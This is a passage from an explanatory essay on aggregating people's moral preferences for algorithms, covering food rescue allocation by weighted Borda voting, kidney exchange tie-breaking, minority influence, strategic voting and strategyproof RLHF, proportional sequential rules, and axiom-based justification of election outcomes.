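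Finally, participants saw graphs of their two models, labelled only X and Y, along with the cases where the models disagreed, and chose one to vote for them. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model and five the hand-written one. For many of the ten, the learned model was more recent, so it was closer to what they currently thought. One recipient chose his hand-written rules even though they predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and he trusted his written principles more than his case-by-case answers.

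The two methods sometimes brought out different values in the same person. When one staff member compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and gave travel time a lot of weight. When she wrote rules, she favoured poorer neighbourhoods. She chose the learned model, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. If the researchers had used only the written rules, she would have voted for a more egalitarian policy. A prediction score cannot show which of the two better represents her values, because the test questions were also pairwise comparisons and so favour the thinking that comparisons encourage.

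### How many votes each group got

All but one participant thought a person's influence should depend on their role. The researchers asked how much weight each group should have and averaged the answers. They then divided each group's share of 100 votes equally among its members.

| Group | Models | Votes for the group | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
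| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteer drivers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

Each staff member therefore had about as many votes as five recipient organisations. Participants justified this by saying that the staff run the service and know it best. They gave donors the least weight because donors have no part in the process after they give the food away, and the donors mostly agreed.

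Letting the voters set these weights partly answers Baum's complaint that designers have to decide whose views count, but the designers still chose who could propose weights and how to combine the proposals. The result also favours the staff in the panel's main disagreement. Staff tended to put far more weight on travel time and the last donation than on anything else, while the other groups spread their weight fairly evenly over every factor except size. The three staff members broadly agree and hold 46% of the votes, so they can usually pull the result towards their view.

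Participants had less say over the voting rule. The researchers explained the Borda count, and several participants liked that it gave every recipient a score instead of counting only first choices. But three found it hard to think of an alternative, and one recipient said he was fine with Borda because he didn't know how else it could work. Participants accepted the rule without comparing it with an alternative, such as Copeland, on cases where the two would send the food to different places.

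### From ballots to a dispatcher's list

When a donation arrives, each of the 23 models ranks all the eligible recipients. The software adds up the weighted Borda points and takes about five seconds to show the top twelve to the dispatcher, who decides where the donation goes. For each recipient, the screen shows the Borda score next to the maximum possible score, how each group ranked it on average, and any factor on which it is in the top 10%.

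The top twelve often did not include any group's first choice, which is expected because Borda favours compromise options. Seven participants asked to see each group's favourite as well.

Almost all participants were glad that a person would make the final decision. One staff member pointed out that a computer will never know that somebody at a certain organisation loves peaches and bakes peach pies. Others thought the list would make it harder for the dispatcher to favour particular organisations.

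### The comparison with past decisions

Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 donations that 412 Food Rescue handled between March and August 2018, with 380 possible recipients. They compared its choices with the dispatchers' choices.

| | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
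| Gini index (0 = all equal, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income where the food went | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poorer areas and still shortened the typical trip. This is surprising because the vote was meant to settle a conflict between equity and distance. The dispatchers were probably not making the best possible tradeoff between the two. Lee and colleagues say that the dispatchers tended to pick recipients they remembered from recent donations. There were hundreds of recipients to choose from, which left room to improve both equity and distance.

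For the same reason, the test shows little about voting in particular. The only other benchmark was a random choice of recipient, which spread donations even more evenly (a Gini index of 32) but did not favour poorer areas. The researchers did not test a simple formula written by one sensible person, such as a score that combines distance, poverty and weeks since the last donation, which might also have done better than the dispatchers. Measuring what the votes contributed would require comparing such a formula with the voting-based system on cases where they disagree.

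The comparison may also make the system look slightly better than it is. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or did not take that type of food, but a real dispatcher also has to find one that answers the phone and has space for the delivery. Some of the long trips and repeat deliveries in the records may have happened because a better recipient was unavailable that day.

### What the participants thought of it

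In interviews, all participants said that including several groups made them see the algorithm and the nonprofit as fairer. One volunteer called the process "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk". Eight participants came to view 412 Food Rescue more favourably, some because they had seen how hard the decisions were.

Participants also learned about one another's priorities. Staff found that they disagreed about whether to favour mid-sized or large organisations. They had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but learned that some gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. The nonprofit could use this information even if it never automated a decision.

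One volunteer came to trust the organisation less because the staff's models gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors she cared about most. She still called the algorithm fair because a group had made it, but she doubted that everyone had put as much effort into their model as she had.

These opinions come from people who volunteered for the project and, in most cases, spent several sessions with the researchers. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. A recipient organisation that had never heard of the panel might feel differently about losing a delivery because of the panel's vote.

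### What became of the system

In 2019 the voting system was a working prototype. Lee and colleagues had built it into the nonprofit's customer database, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop, and the team said their next step was to deploy it in the field. Procaccia, one of the researchers, still relied on the 2019 results in his 2026 lecture and reported no deployment.

Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue now use a related tool. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, a feature of the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar organisations use. It traces the feature to research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI project. When a dispatcher enters a donation, the software removes recipients that are closed or can't accept the food, then ranks the rest. Recipients that are nearby or haven't received food recently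 rank higher.

This description mentions no panel, individual models or Borda count. The tool doesn't use data on food insecurity, because such data don't exist for every area the platform covers. It therefore leaves out most of the information about need that the Pittsburgh panel voted on. It does account for whether a recipient has enough storage or a refrigerator, neither of which was among the panel's eight factors.

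Lee and colleagues had anticipated something like this, distinguishing direct participation, in which people's models make the decision, from an indirect form, in which designers write the algorithm themselves after learning people's views. The indirect form leaves the organisation in full control. Suggested Nonprofits looks like an example of it, though it is unclear whether the voting version ever ran in daily operation beforehand.

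Early reports on the tool are encouraging. Food Rescue Hero's *2024*, a review of the year posted in January 2025, says that more food went to previously neglected recipients in the few months after the tool became widely available. Ridge, writing on behalf of the platform in *People Over Algorithms*, says that recipients in the lowest quarter by number of deliveries have since received twice as many. Both claims come from the organisation itself, and neither has a comparison group. Recipients with unusually few deliveries in one period would tend to get more in the next even without the tool.

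*RescueLens* (2025) describes a language-model tool that sorts volunteers' feedback and suggests which donors and recipients to contact. 412 Food Rescue has adopted it, so general reluctance to use research software doesn't explain why the votes are missing. A ranked list based on a few known factors may be easier to maintain than a panel, which needs new members when people leave and new comparisons when a factor changes. A platform that serves many cities would also need a panel in each.

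### How kidney exchange works

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to give one but is medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. Two patients can both have a transplant if each is compatible with the other's donor.

Kidney exchange software represents each patient-donor pair as a point and draws an arrow from one pair to another if the first pair's donor can give to the second pair's patient. A loop of arrows is a possible set of transplants. Surgeons must carry out all the transplants in a loop at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. This usually limits loops to between two and four pairs. Some exchanges also use chains, which start with a donor who gives a kidney without asking for one in return.

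Each pair can take part in only one loop or chain, and the software looks for the combination that gives the most patients a kidney. When loops can include three or more pairs, this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use optimisation algorithms to solve it.

Several combinations often tie for the most transplants. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so either way two patients get a kidney and one of the type B patients has to wait. If the software counts only transplants, how it searches determines which one. Real exchanges usually add weights to prioritise some matches. In the US exchange, a committee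 sets these weights using factors such as which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient has ever donated an organ.

### Scores from 289 people

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) wanted to base the tie-breaking on the public's moral judgements. They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which patient attributes a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Eighty answers favoured considering age and ten opposed it. Health-related behaviour such as drinking came next, with 53 for and 5 against, followed by other aspects of health, with 44 for and 9 against. The researchers kept these three and dropped the rest, including dependants, which came fourth with 18 for and 5 against. Most people found it unacceptable to consider race.

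These counts reflect what came to people's minds as well as what they approve of. The question mentioned age as an example, which probably increased its count. Few people mentioned criminal records, but more might have accepted them as a factor if asked directly. Some of the kidney surveys described earlier included dependants or criminal records, but that doesn't show whether people think an exchange should consider them.

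The researchers then gave the three remaining attributes two values each, which made eight types of patient, and showed another 289 workers all 28 possible pairs. The score in the last column comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's answers together.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | How often chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | none | 94% | 1.000 |
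| 30 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | none | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | none | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | none | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

If two patients have scores *p* and *q*, the model predicts that a randomly chosen respondent prefers the first with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*). For the top two rows this is 1/(1 + 0.236), or about 81%.

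The researchers pooled all 8,092 answers into one set of scores rather than modeling each respondent separately. The system therefore holds no vote, and it does not count respondents' preferences again when the exchange runs.

The ranking of the eight patient types is the same as the one a Borda count would give, although the researchers didn't hold an election. Each respondent compared every pair of types, so if their answers are consistent, the number of times they chose a type equals the number of Borda points it would get on their ballot. When everyone answers every question, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by total wins, which here are the total Borda points.

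### What the scores don't measure

The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret than their order. If 90% of people prefer one patient to another, the formula gives the first a score nine times as high, but Noothigattu and colleagues warned that saving that patient need not be worth nine times as much. The percentage measures how many people share a preference, which may be very slight. If everyone preferred the lighter drinker of two otherwise identical patients, the ratio between the scores would be infinite.

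Freedman and colleagues accept that a transplant for the top type is not four times as important as one for the second, even though the top type scores more than four times as high. They therefore use the scores only to break ties. The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then solves the problem again, requiring at least that number, and picks the combination with the highest total score.

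This restriction matters because, if the scores were ordinary weights, one transplant for the top type would count for more than four for the second type, whose scores add up to 0.945. It would also outweigh about 360 transplants for the bottom type. The software could then leave many people without a kidney to save one healthy 30-year-old. The respondents never endorsed such a trade-off, because every question compared one patient with one other.

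The objection still applies to ties that involve several patients. Suppose one combination saves a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, while another saves two of the second type. The first has the higher total, 1.003 to 0.472. Freedman and colleagues also tried scores that keep the same order but fall in equal steps from 1 for the top type to 0.993 for the bottom one. With those scores, the second combination has the higher total, 1.998 to 1.993. The survey gives no reason to prefer either set of scores.

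In their simulations, however, the two sets matched each type of patient at nearly the same rate, so such cases apparently don't matter much overall. This answers the objection in practice, but only for a system that prioritizes the number of transplants.

### Who gains and who loses

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times for each algorithm. The ordinary algorithm and the one with tie-breaking both matched about 62% of pairs. The ordinary algorithm gave every type of patient roughly the same chance of a match, while the one with tie-breaking matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type.

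Almost all of this change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood, the donor has type AB, or both. Easier pairs usually found a match under either algorithm. Tie-breaking applies only when the number of lives saved is equal, but it had a large effect on the harder pairs' chances. It can therefore matter a lot to a 70-year-old patient with type O blood who used to drink.

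Part of the reason is that every tie between the same two types goes the same way, however divided people are. The scores imply that about 60% of respondents would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old who rarely drinks, if neither has other health problems. When the choice is only between these two, the older patient always loses, although about 40% of people would have chosen that patient.

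In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) tried to give such disagreements some influence. She used the same survey answers to estimate how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. Whenever a new pair joins the simulated exchange, the software draws one set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score everyone who could receive that pair's kidney. This works roughly like asking a random member of the public about each donor, so a view that 40% of people hold will sometimes prevail. The software still puts the number of transplants ahead of these scores.

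Freedman found that this method gave donations a better average rank than either fixed scores or no scores at all. The measure favours the new method, though, because it ranks donations by the same randomly drawn weights that the new method used to choose them. The other two algorithms did not use those weights. The result shows that the method works as intended, but not that people would prefer it. Some might object that a patient's chance of a kidney should not depend on a random draw of somebody's moral views, even if the minority would otherwise never win.

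Freedman and colleagues advise against using their survey weights in a real exchange. Age would need more than two values, and whoever makes the judgements should hear from experts, for instance about the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They also want patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff to take part, since online workers may not represent the public, let alone the people affected. They claim there is no fundamental technical obstacle to doing this.

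### Why these problems were manageable

Both projects described their options with only a few features. The kidney exchange project used three yes-or-no attributes, so 28 questions cover every possible comparison, and the software never has to predict how people would judge a type of patient they haven't seen. The food rescue models did have to make such predictions, but they were trained on 40 or more answers from each person to learn how much eight factors mattered. The Moral Machine system had fewer answers per person than weights to learn.

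The options were also fixed in advance. 412 Food Rescue has a list of recipients, and medical compatibility determines which transplants are possible. A food donation goes to one recipient, so the models can rank the candidates. Kidney exchange is harder in this respect because the software chooses among combinations of patients, and there are far too many combinations to rank. It has to add up the patients' scores instead, which is why the sizes of the scores became an issue.

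The stakeholders are fairly easy to identify in both cases. Lee and colleagues could name four groups and recruit from each, though they left out the clients. Freedman and colleagues could also name the stakeholders in a kidney exchange, but did not survey them.

Finally, both projects limited the influence of the judgements they collected. At 412 Food Rescue a dispatcher could ignore the recommended list, and in the kidney simulations the number of transplants took priority over any score. These limits reduce the harm that a bad prediction or an objectionable majority preference can do, but they also mean that neither project tested what happens when predicted votes alone decide something important.

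The same conditions make it easier to do without a vote, because a designer can write a reasonable formula by hand if a few known factors describe every option and a person checks the result. Food Rescue Hero seems to have done this. A vote may still make the formula more acceptable to the people it affects, and the Pittsburgh interviews give some support for this. Voting would probably make the most difference where people disagree sharply about the weights, but Lee and colleagues found broad agreement on the main principles and leave polarised groups to future work.

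## Minorities, strategic answers and repeated decisions

When an electorate is polarised, averaging people's preferences, as the Moral Machine system does, gives the smaller side less than its share. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* with a population of two groups. The minority is a fraction α of the voters, less than half. Everyone within a group has the same preferences, represented by a unit vector of feature weights.

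### How much a minority gets from an average

Only the direction of the averaged vector affects which outcome scores highest. Let θ be the angle between the two groups' vectors, and φ the angle between the majority's vector and the average. If the majority's vector lies along a horizontal axis, the average reaches 1 − α + α cos θ along that axis and α sin θ above it, so

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ).

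Feffer and colleagues assume that the difference between two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction. The two groups then rank a share θ/180° of all pairs of outcomes differently, and these pairs are the disputes. The average disagrees with the majority on a share φ/180° of pairs. Since the average lies between the two groups' vectors, it agrees with the minority whenever it disagrees with the majority. The minority therefore wins φ/θ of the disputes. Feffer and colleagues arrive at the same ratio, which gives these values:

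| Minority's share of voters | Disputes won, groups 30° apart | 90° apart | 150° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 45% | 44.9% | 43.7% | 36.4% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and the shortfall grows with the angle between the two groups' weights. At 90°, the groups care about unrelated things. Suppose 70% of voters care only about how many people survive, and 30% only about saving the young. The average weights are 0.7 for numbers and 0.3 for youth, so the minority wins a dispute only if the difference in youth is more than 7/3 times the difference in numbers. At 150°, the groups' weights largely oppose each other and most of the minority's influence cancels out, and at 180° the minority never wins.

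Whether averaging is unfair to a minority depends on the standard used. It is more generous than majority rule, because the 70% would win every time if the same people voted separately on each dispute. But Feffer and colleagues find that it falls short of proportionality, the requirement that a group's influence match its share of the voters.

These results assume that all vectors have length 1. In the actual Moral Machine system, consistent voters get longer vectors, so a minority can also get too much influence. If the 30% minority had vectors three times as long as the majority's, and the two groups' vectors were 90° apart, the minority would win about 58% of the disputes.

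### When voters exaggerate

Feffer and colleagues also drop the assumption that everyone answers honestly. They treat the vote as a game in which each group may report any vector of length 1 and wants the average to be as close as possible to its true preferences. They prove that the majority can always cancel out the minority's report, so that the average points in exactly the direction the majority wants.

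In the example with numbers and youth, the majority doesn't care about age, but it could report a weight of 0.90 on numbers and −0.43 on youth, as if it preferred to sacrifice the young. The average weight on youth is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is about zero, and the minority loses every dispute. The minority cannot counter this, because its honest report already moves the average as far towards youth as any report could.

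These two reports form an equilibrium, meaning that neither group can do better by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists exactly when θ is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)). The limit is about 155° for a 30% minority and 125° for a 45% minority. Whenever an equilibrium exists, the majority wins every dispute. Beyond the limit, at least one group has a reason to change its report, whatever the two groups report.

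Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members need not conspire. Each member only has to know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups, because the report that is best for the group is also best for each member. However, one person among 1.3 million can hardly move the average, so an individual has little reason to work out the best lie.

### Why no ordinary voting rule prevents this

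Voters can still gain by lying when a system counts ballots instead of averaging weights. In the five-voter election from the first section, three voters rank the recipients A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Borda elects B with 7 points to A's 6. If two of the three A-supporters falsely rank B last, B falls to 5 points and A wins.

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that very few voting rules are strategyproof. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that accept any rankings, always choose a single winner without using chance, and allow at least three different options to win. The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter always gets the option they rank highest among those that can win.

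As with Arrow's theorem, there are ways around this. In a simple majority vote between two options, lying can only hurt the voter's own side. With more options, using the median answer removes the incentive to lie if voters' preferences are single-peaked. Suppose each person names the number of extra miles worth driving to reach a poorer pantry, and the system uses the median. Someone who wants a higher number than the median can change the result only by naming a number below it, which moves the median further from what they want.

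When there are many features, a designer can take the median of each weight separately. Feffer and colleagues report that no individual can gain by lying under this rule, although a group acting together sometimes can. In their two-group population, neither group has a reason to lie, but the minority does even worse than when honest answers are averaged. More than half the voters have the majority's weights, so the median of every weight is the majority's, and the minority loses every dispute. Another kind of median, the vector with the smallest total distance to the voters' vectors, is not strategyproof in general.

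The other option is to use chance, as in a random dictatorship, where the system draws one voter at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a voter's answers matter only when that voter alone decides the case. A 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average. Freedman's method for kidney exchange, which draws moral weights at random, is similar.

Critics object that a random dictatorship leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. The objection is stronger if the system draws only once. If a carmaker drew one person's values for its whole fleet, a 30% minority would have a 30% chance of deciding every dilemma and would otherwise have no influence. Drawing again for each dilemma gives both groups some influence, but cars could then act differently in identical situations.

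### Would anyone lie in a moral survey?

The theorem shows that people can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying, but not that they actually lie. To lie successfully, a person needs some idea of how others will answer and how the system will count the answers, and enough influence to make the effort worthwhile. They also have to care more about the result than about answering truthfully.

Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically. Each was one of more than a million, and no car was going to use the results. An organised campaign of a thousand people could still have shifted the average somewhat, though one person could not. Participants in the kidney surveys also had nothing to gain from answering strategically.

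Strategic answers are more plausible in the food rescue panel, because it was small, its members had heard how the Borda count works, and the recipient organisations stood to gain or lose deliveries. A small pantry could have exaggerated how much it cared about small organisations. But the panel members answered before they knew which donations would arrive, and the learned models used only eight general factors. A pantry could therefore make itself somewhat more likely to receive food in general, but could not target a particular donation, and the same lie would have helped every other small pantry.

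Voters may exaggerate their views for moral reasons as well as selfish ones. Someone who believes that the majority's view will lead to children's deaths, for example, may feel obliged to exaggerate. People with strong convictions therefore have a reason to exaggerate that people with mild ones lack, and a moral vote is likely to attract people with strong convictions.

### Strategic labelers in AI training

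Companies that train AI systems also collect comparisons from people, called labelers, and often use these comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, the comparisons train a reward model that scores a system's outputs, and the scores steer the system's training. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if some labelers answer strategically, for example to make a language model favour their politics. In the paper's model, each of *k* labelers has a vector of weights but may answer as if they had a different one. The designers want the system's behaviour to give labelers the highest average satisfaction.

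Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for combining the preferences of diverse labelers can be manipulated. For one of them, they show that a single strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, one labeler strongly disagrees with all the others and claims to care a great deal about a feature that no labeler really cares about. This is the same kind of lie as the majority's invented dislike of the young in the example above.

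Completely preventing manipulation can also lower average satisfaction. Using the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, where *k* is the number of labelers. Suppose each of ten labelers has a favourite behaviour that the other nine consider worthless, and all ten like a compromise almost as much as their favourite. A method that follows one labeler fully satisfies that person and gives the others nothing, which is about a tenth of what the compromise would achieve. A random dictatorship does no better, because it can only select some labeler's favourite and the compromise is nobody's favourite.

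Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method under which labelers can gain little by lying. It estimates each labeler's weights, with a range of uncertainty, and takes the median of each weight across labelers. Because the weights are uncertain, many medians are possible. The method scores each way the system could behave using the medians least favourable to that behaviour, then chooses the behaviour with the highest score.

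The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each labeler answers, so four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The comparisons also have to cover everything the system might do, because a lie could push it towards unusual behaviour. With honest labelers, the system approaches the best possible result as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. But one part of the error bound grows with *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of labelers, so if the number of labelers doubles, each must answer four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

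The guarantee against lying assumes that the system can vary each feature of its behaviour independently. This seems doubtful for a language model, since a more cautious answer, for example, may also be less informative. The guarantee of a good result also requires the median to be close to the average when there are many labelers. In a population split 70 to 30, the median stays at the majority's view, away from the average, however many people take part. The method therefore protects a majority from one manipulative labeler, but gives a large minority no influence on the weights where the groups differ.

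### Taking turns over many decisions

When a single vote decides between two options, the minority gets nothing. A system that makes thousands of decisions can let different groups prevail in different cases. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules for doing this. In each round, every voter approves one or more options and the rule picks one. If the rule always picks the option with the most approvals, a group of 51% that always agrees decides every round. Chandak and colleagues instead require that if 30% of the voters agree in every round, they should approve of at least 30% of the decisions.

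Sequential Phragmén is one rule that meets a version of this requirement. It is based on a method Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing the Swedish parliament. Each decision creates a fixed burden, which the rule shares among the voters who approved the chosen option. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest burden on any voter as low as possible, so voters who have already got many decisions they wanted tend to lose to voters who have got few.

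Suppose 70 voters always want option *a*, 30 always want option *b*, and there are ten decisions. Each decision carries an arbitrary burden of 210 points, split equally among the winning option's supporters, so each majority voter takes on 3 points when *a* wins and each minority voter takes on 7 when *b* wins. The table shows the total burden each supporter would have if their option won the round.

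| Round | Each *a*-supporter if *a* wins | Each *b*-supporter if *b* wins | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | *a* |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | *a* |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | *b* |
| 4 | 9 | 14 | *a* |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | *a* |
| 6 | 15 | 14 | *b* |
| 7 | 15 | 21 | *a* |
| 8 | 18 | 21 | *a* |
| 9 and 10 | 21 | 21 | one each |

The majority gets seven decisions and the minority three. Honest averaging would have given the minority fewer than three on average, and a separate majority vote in each round would have given it none.

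The method of equal shares, which the Aarau study used for budgets, reaches the same total in a different order. Each voter starts with a budget of 1, and each decision costs 100/10 = 10, split equally among supporters of the winning option. Each *a*-supporter pays 1/7 when *a* wins, and each *b*-supporter pays 1/3 when *b* wins. The rule picks the option that costs each supporter less, so *a* wins the first seven rounds. This uses up the majority's budget, so *b* wins the last three.

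Waiting until the end is risky for the minority. In a variant that Chandak and colleagues describe, the 30 minority voters agree in the first seven rounds, but each wants something different in the last three. In those last rounds, no option they support has enough backers to pay the price of 10, and under the usual ways of filling the remaining rounds the majority gets all ten decisions. Sequential Phragmén would still give the minority two of the first seven decisions.

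Proportional Approval Voting considers all ten decisions at once. It gives a voter's first approved decision a value of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, and picks the sequence with the highest total across voters. Giving the majority a seventh decision adds 70/7 = 10 points and removes the minority's fourth, worth 30/4 = 7.5. Giving the majority an eighth would add only 70/8 = 8.75 and remove the minority's third, worth 30/3 = 10. The best split is again seven to three.

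This rule has the strongest guarantees of the three, including for groups that agree in only some of the rounds, but it requires everyone's preferences for every round in advance. The method of equal shares requires only the number of rounds in advance. Sequential Phragmén requires neither, so it is the only one of the three that suits an AI system facing an open-ended series of cases. Its guarantee is weaker because a different member may approve each decision that counts towards the group's share.

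The guarantees also count decisions that everyone approves. If the two groups agree on five of the ten cases, the 30% minority approves at least half the decisions, which satisfies the guarantees even if it loses all five disputes. Sequential Phragmén would give the minority one of those disputes if the five agreed cases came first.

Voters can gain by lying here too. If the minority pretended not to like the five options that everyone wanted, only the majority would bear the burden for those options, and the minority would win three of the five disputes instead of one. Chandak and colleagues point out that no proportional rule can be strategyproof in this setting, by a known impossibility result.

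### Countries as voters

Chandak and colleagues tested these rules on the Moral Machine data. They fitted one preference model to each of the 197 countries with more than 100 responses and used the models as voters. For comparison, they trained a single combined model on 100 responses from each country. In each of 100 rounds, each country approved its favourite of 100 outcomes.

In 84% of rounds, the combined model made the same choice as simple approval voting, where the option with the most approvals wins. The two methods also produced nearly the same average satisfaction and inequality between countries. Training on equal amounts of data from every country therefore didn't give the countries proportional influence. The three rules above, and two earlier rules with similar aims, spread satisfaction much more evenly, and the countries among the least satisfied approved more of the decisions.

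The researchers chose outcomes on which the countries disagreed. With randomly chosen outcomes, the countries tended to approve the same ones, so a proportional rule had less to correct. Each country had one vote, whatever its population, and one model for all its respondents. A minority within a country may therefore be as poorly represented in that country's model as small countries are in the combined one. Chandak and colleagues call the experiment small and say it does not show that such models are fit to automate moral reasoning.

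Proportional rules don't necessarily lower average satisfaction by much. Chandak and colleagues ran them on ballots from US elections in 15 counties in California and Colorado. Compared with picking the most popular option for each office or ballot question, Proportional Approval Voting made satisfaction more equal and lowered the average by an almost negligible amount.

### When a minority should not get its share

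Proportional rules divide decisions among groups of voters according to each group's size. This makes sense when voters disagree about how to balance considerations they all accept. If 70% of a food rescue panel puts distance first and 30% puts need first, it seems reasonable to let need decide three deliveries in ten, and nobody has a strong complaint if distance decides the other seven.

Proportionality makes less sense when one side thinks the other's choice would wrong somebody. Suppose 30% of voters wanted a kidney exchange to pass over patients of a certain race. A proportional rule would let them decide three cases in ten. The patients who missed out on a kidney, who may not be voters themselves, would not care that the voters had been treated fairly. The 70% who consider this a serious wrong would not see allowing it in three cases out of ten as a compromise.

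This objection also applies to majority rule. If the racists were the 70%, a majority vote would give them every case and a proportional rule would give them seven in ten. The remedy for both is to use rights to exclude certain choices before any vote. The remaining disagreements are then better suited to a rule that shares decisions proportionally.

Even then, taking turns means treating similar people differently. In the ten-round example, the case in round 3 goes the minority's way only because of how the first two were decided. A pantry that loses a delivery for this reason can expect another next week, but a patient who loses a kidney may not get a second chance. The rules also count every decision equally, so the minority could win three trivial cases and lose seven important ones. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting decisions by importance, but someone would have to set the weights.

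The designer also has to decide which disagreements people can settle by sharing, and voters may disagree about that too. On the food rescue panel, some voters might see a delivery to the animal shelter as one reasonable use of food among many, while others might think it wrongs the hungry people who could have eaten the food.

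## Explaining a collective decision from accepted principles

Suppose the five-voter election from the first section decides which pantry receives a real food delivery. Three voters rank the pantries A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The system uses Borda, so the food goes to Pantry B. The staff of Pantry A want to know why they lost when three of the five voters ranked them first.

The system could report the count, 7 points for B and 6 for A, which anyone with the ballots can check. But Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainable Voting* that the count only shows that the system applied its rule correctly, and gives people little reason to think the decision was good.

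The system could also show which facts about the ballots determined the result. *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024) develops this approach for rules that award points by position, as Borda does. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of facts about the ballots that guarantees the result, whatever the other facts are. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of changes that would alter the result. For example, A would have won outright if both minority voters had ranked it second instead of last. Such an explanation gives the pantry more information than the count does, but it still assumes the Borda rule.

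A more ambitious answer is a proof that principles the staff already accept force the result. It need not mention Borda at all.

### What counts as a justification

Cailloux and Endriss proposed such proofs for Borda in 2016, in *Arguing about Voting Rules*. Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, extended the idea to any list of axioms. Their method takes a profile, the outcome to justify and a list of axioms that the audience might accept. If it succeeds, it returns the axioms it used and the particular applications of them that make up the proof. The result must meet four conditions:

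- Every voting rule that obeys these applications elects the outcome, and the proof would fail without any one of them.
- Each application is an instance of one of the axioms used.
- Those axioms are all on the list.
- At least one voting rule satisfies all of them.

Without the last condition, a designer could prove any outcome from contradictory axioms. The condition also prevents the same axioms from justifying two different outcomes for the same ballots, since no rule can produce both.

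### A short proof and a longer one

Boixel and Endriss give an example in which two voters rank the options A, B, C and a third ranks them C, B, A. Counting ties, there are seven possible outcomes. Three axioms are enough to exclude all of them except a win for A:

1. Faithfulness requires that if only one person votes, that person's first choice wins. If the first voter voted alone, A would win.
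2. Cancellation requires that if every head-to-head contest is a tie, all options win together. The other two voters have exactly opposite rankings, so between them A, B and C tie.
3. Reinforcement requires that if two separate groups have any winners in common, exactly those options win when the groups vote together. The only winner the two groups share is A, so A wins.

The delivery to Pantry B is harder to explain. The proof below also uses anonymity and neutrality, which require a rule to treat all voters alike and all options alike, but it needs two more axioms. The Pareto principle excludes any option that every voter ranks below the same alternative. Positive responsiveness requires that if a winning option moves up on someone's ballot, it becomes the only winner.

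| Step | Ballots | Winners | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC, BAC | A, B | Both voters prefer A to C, so C loses (Pareto). A and B have matching positions, so they tie (anonymity, neutrality). |
| 2 | ABC, BCA, CAB | A, B, C | All three have matching positions (anonymity, neutrality). |
| 3 | All five ballots from steps 1 and 2 | A, B | These are the shared winners (reinforcement). |
| 4 | BAC, CAB | A, B, C | The rankings are opposite (cancellation). |
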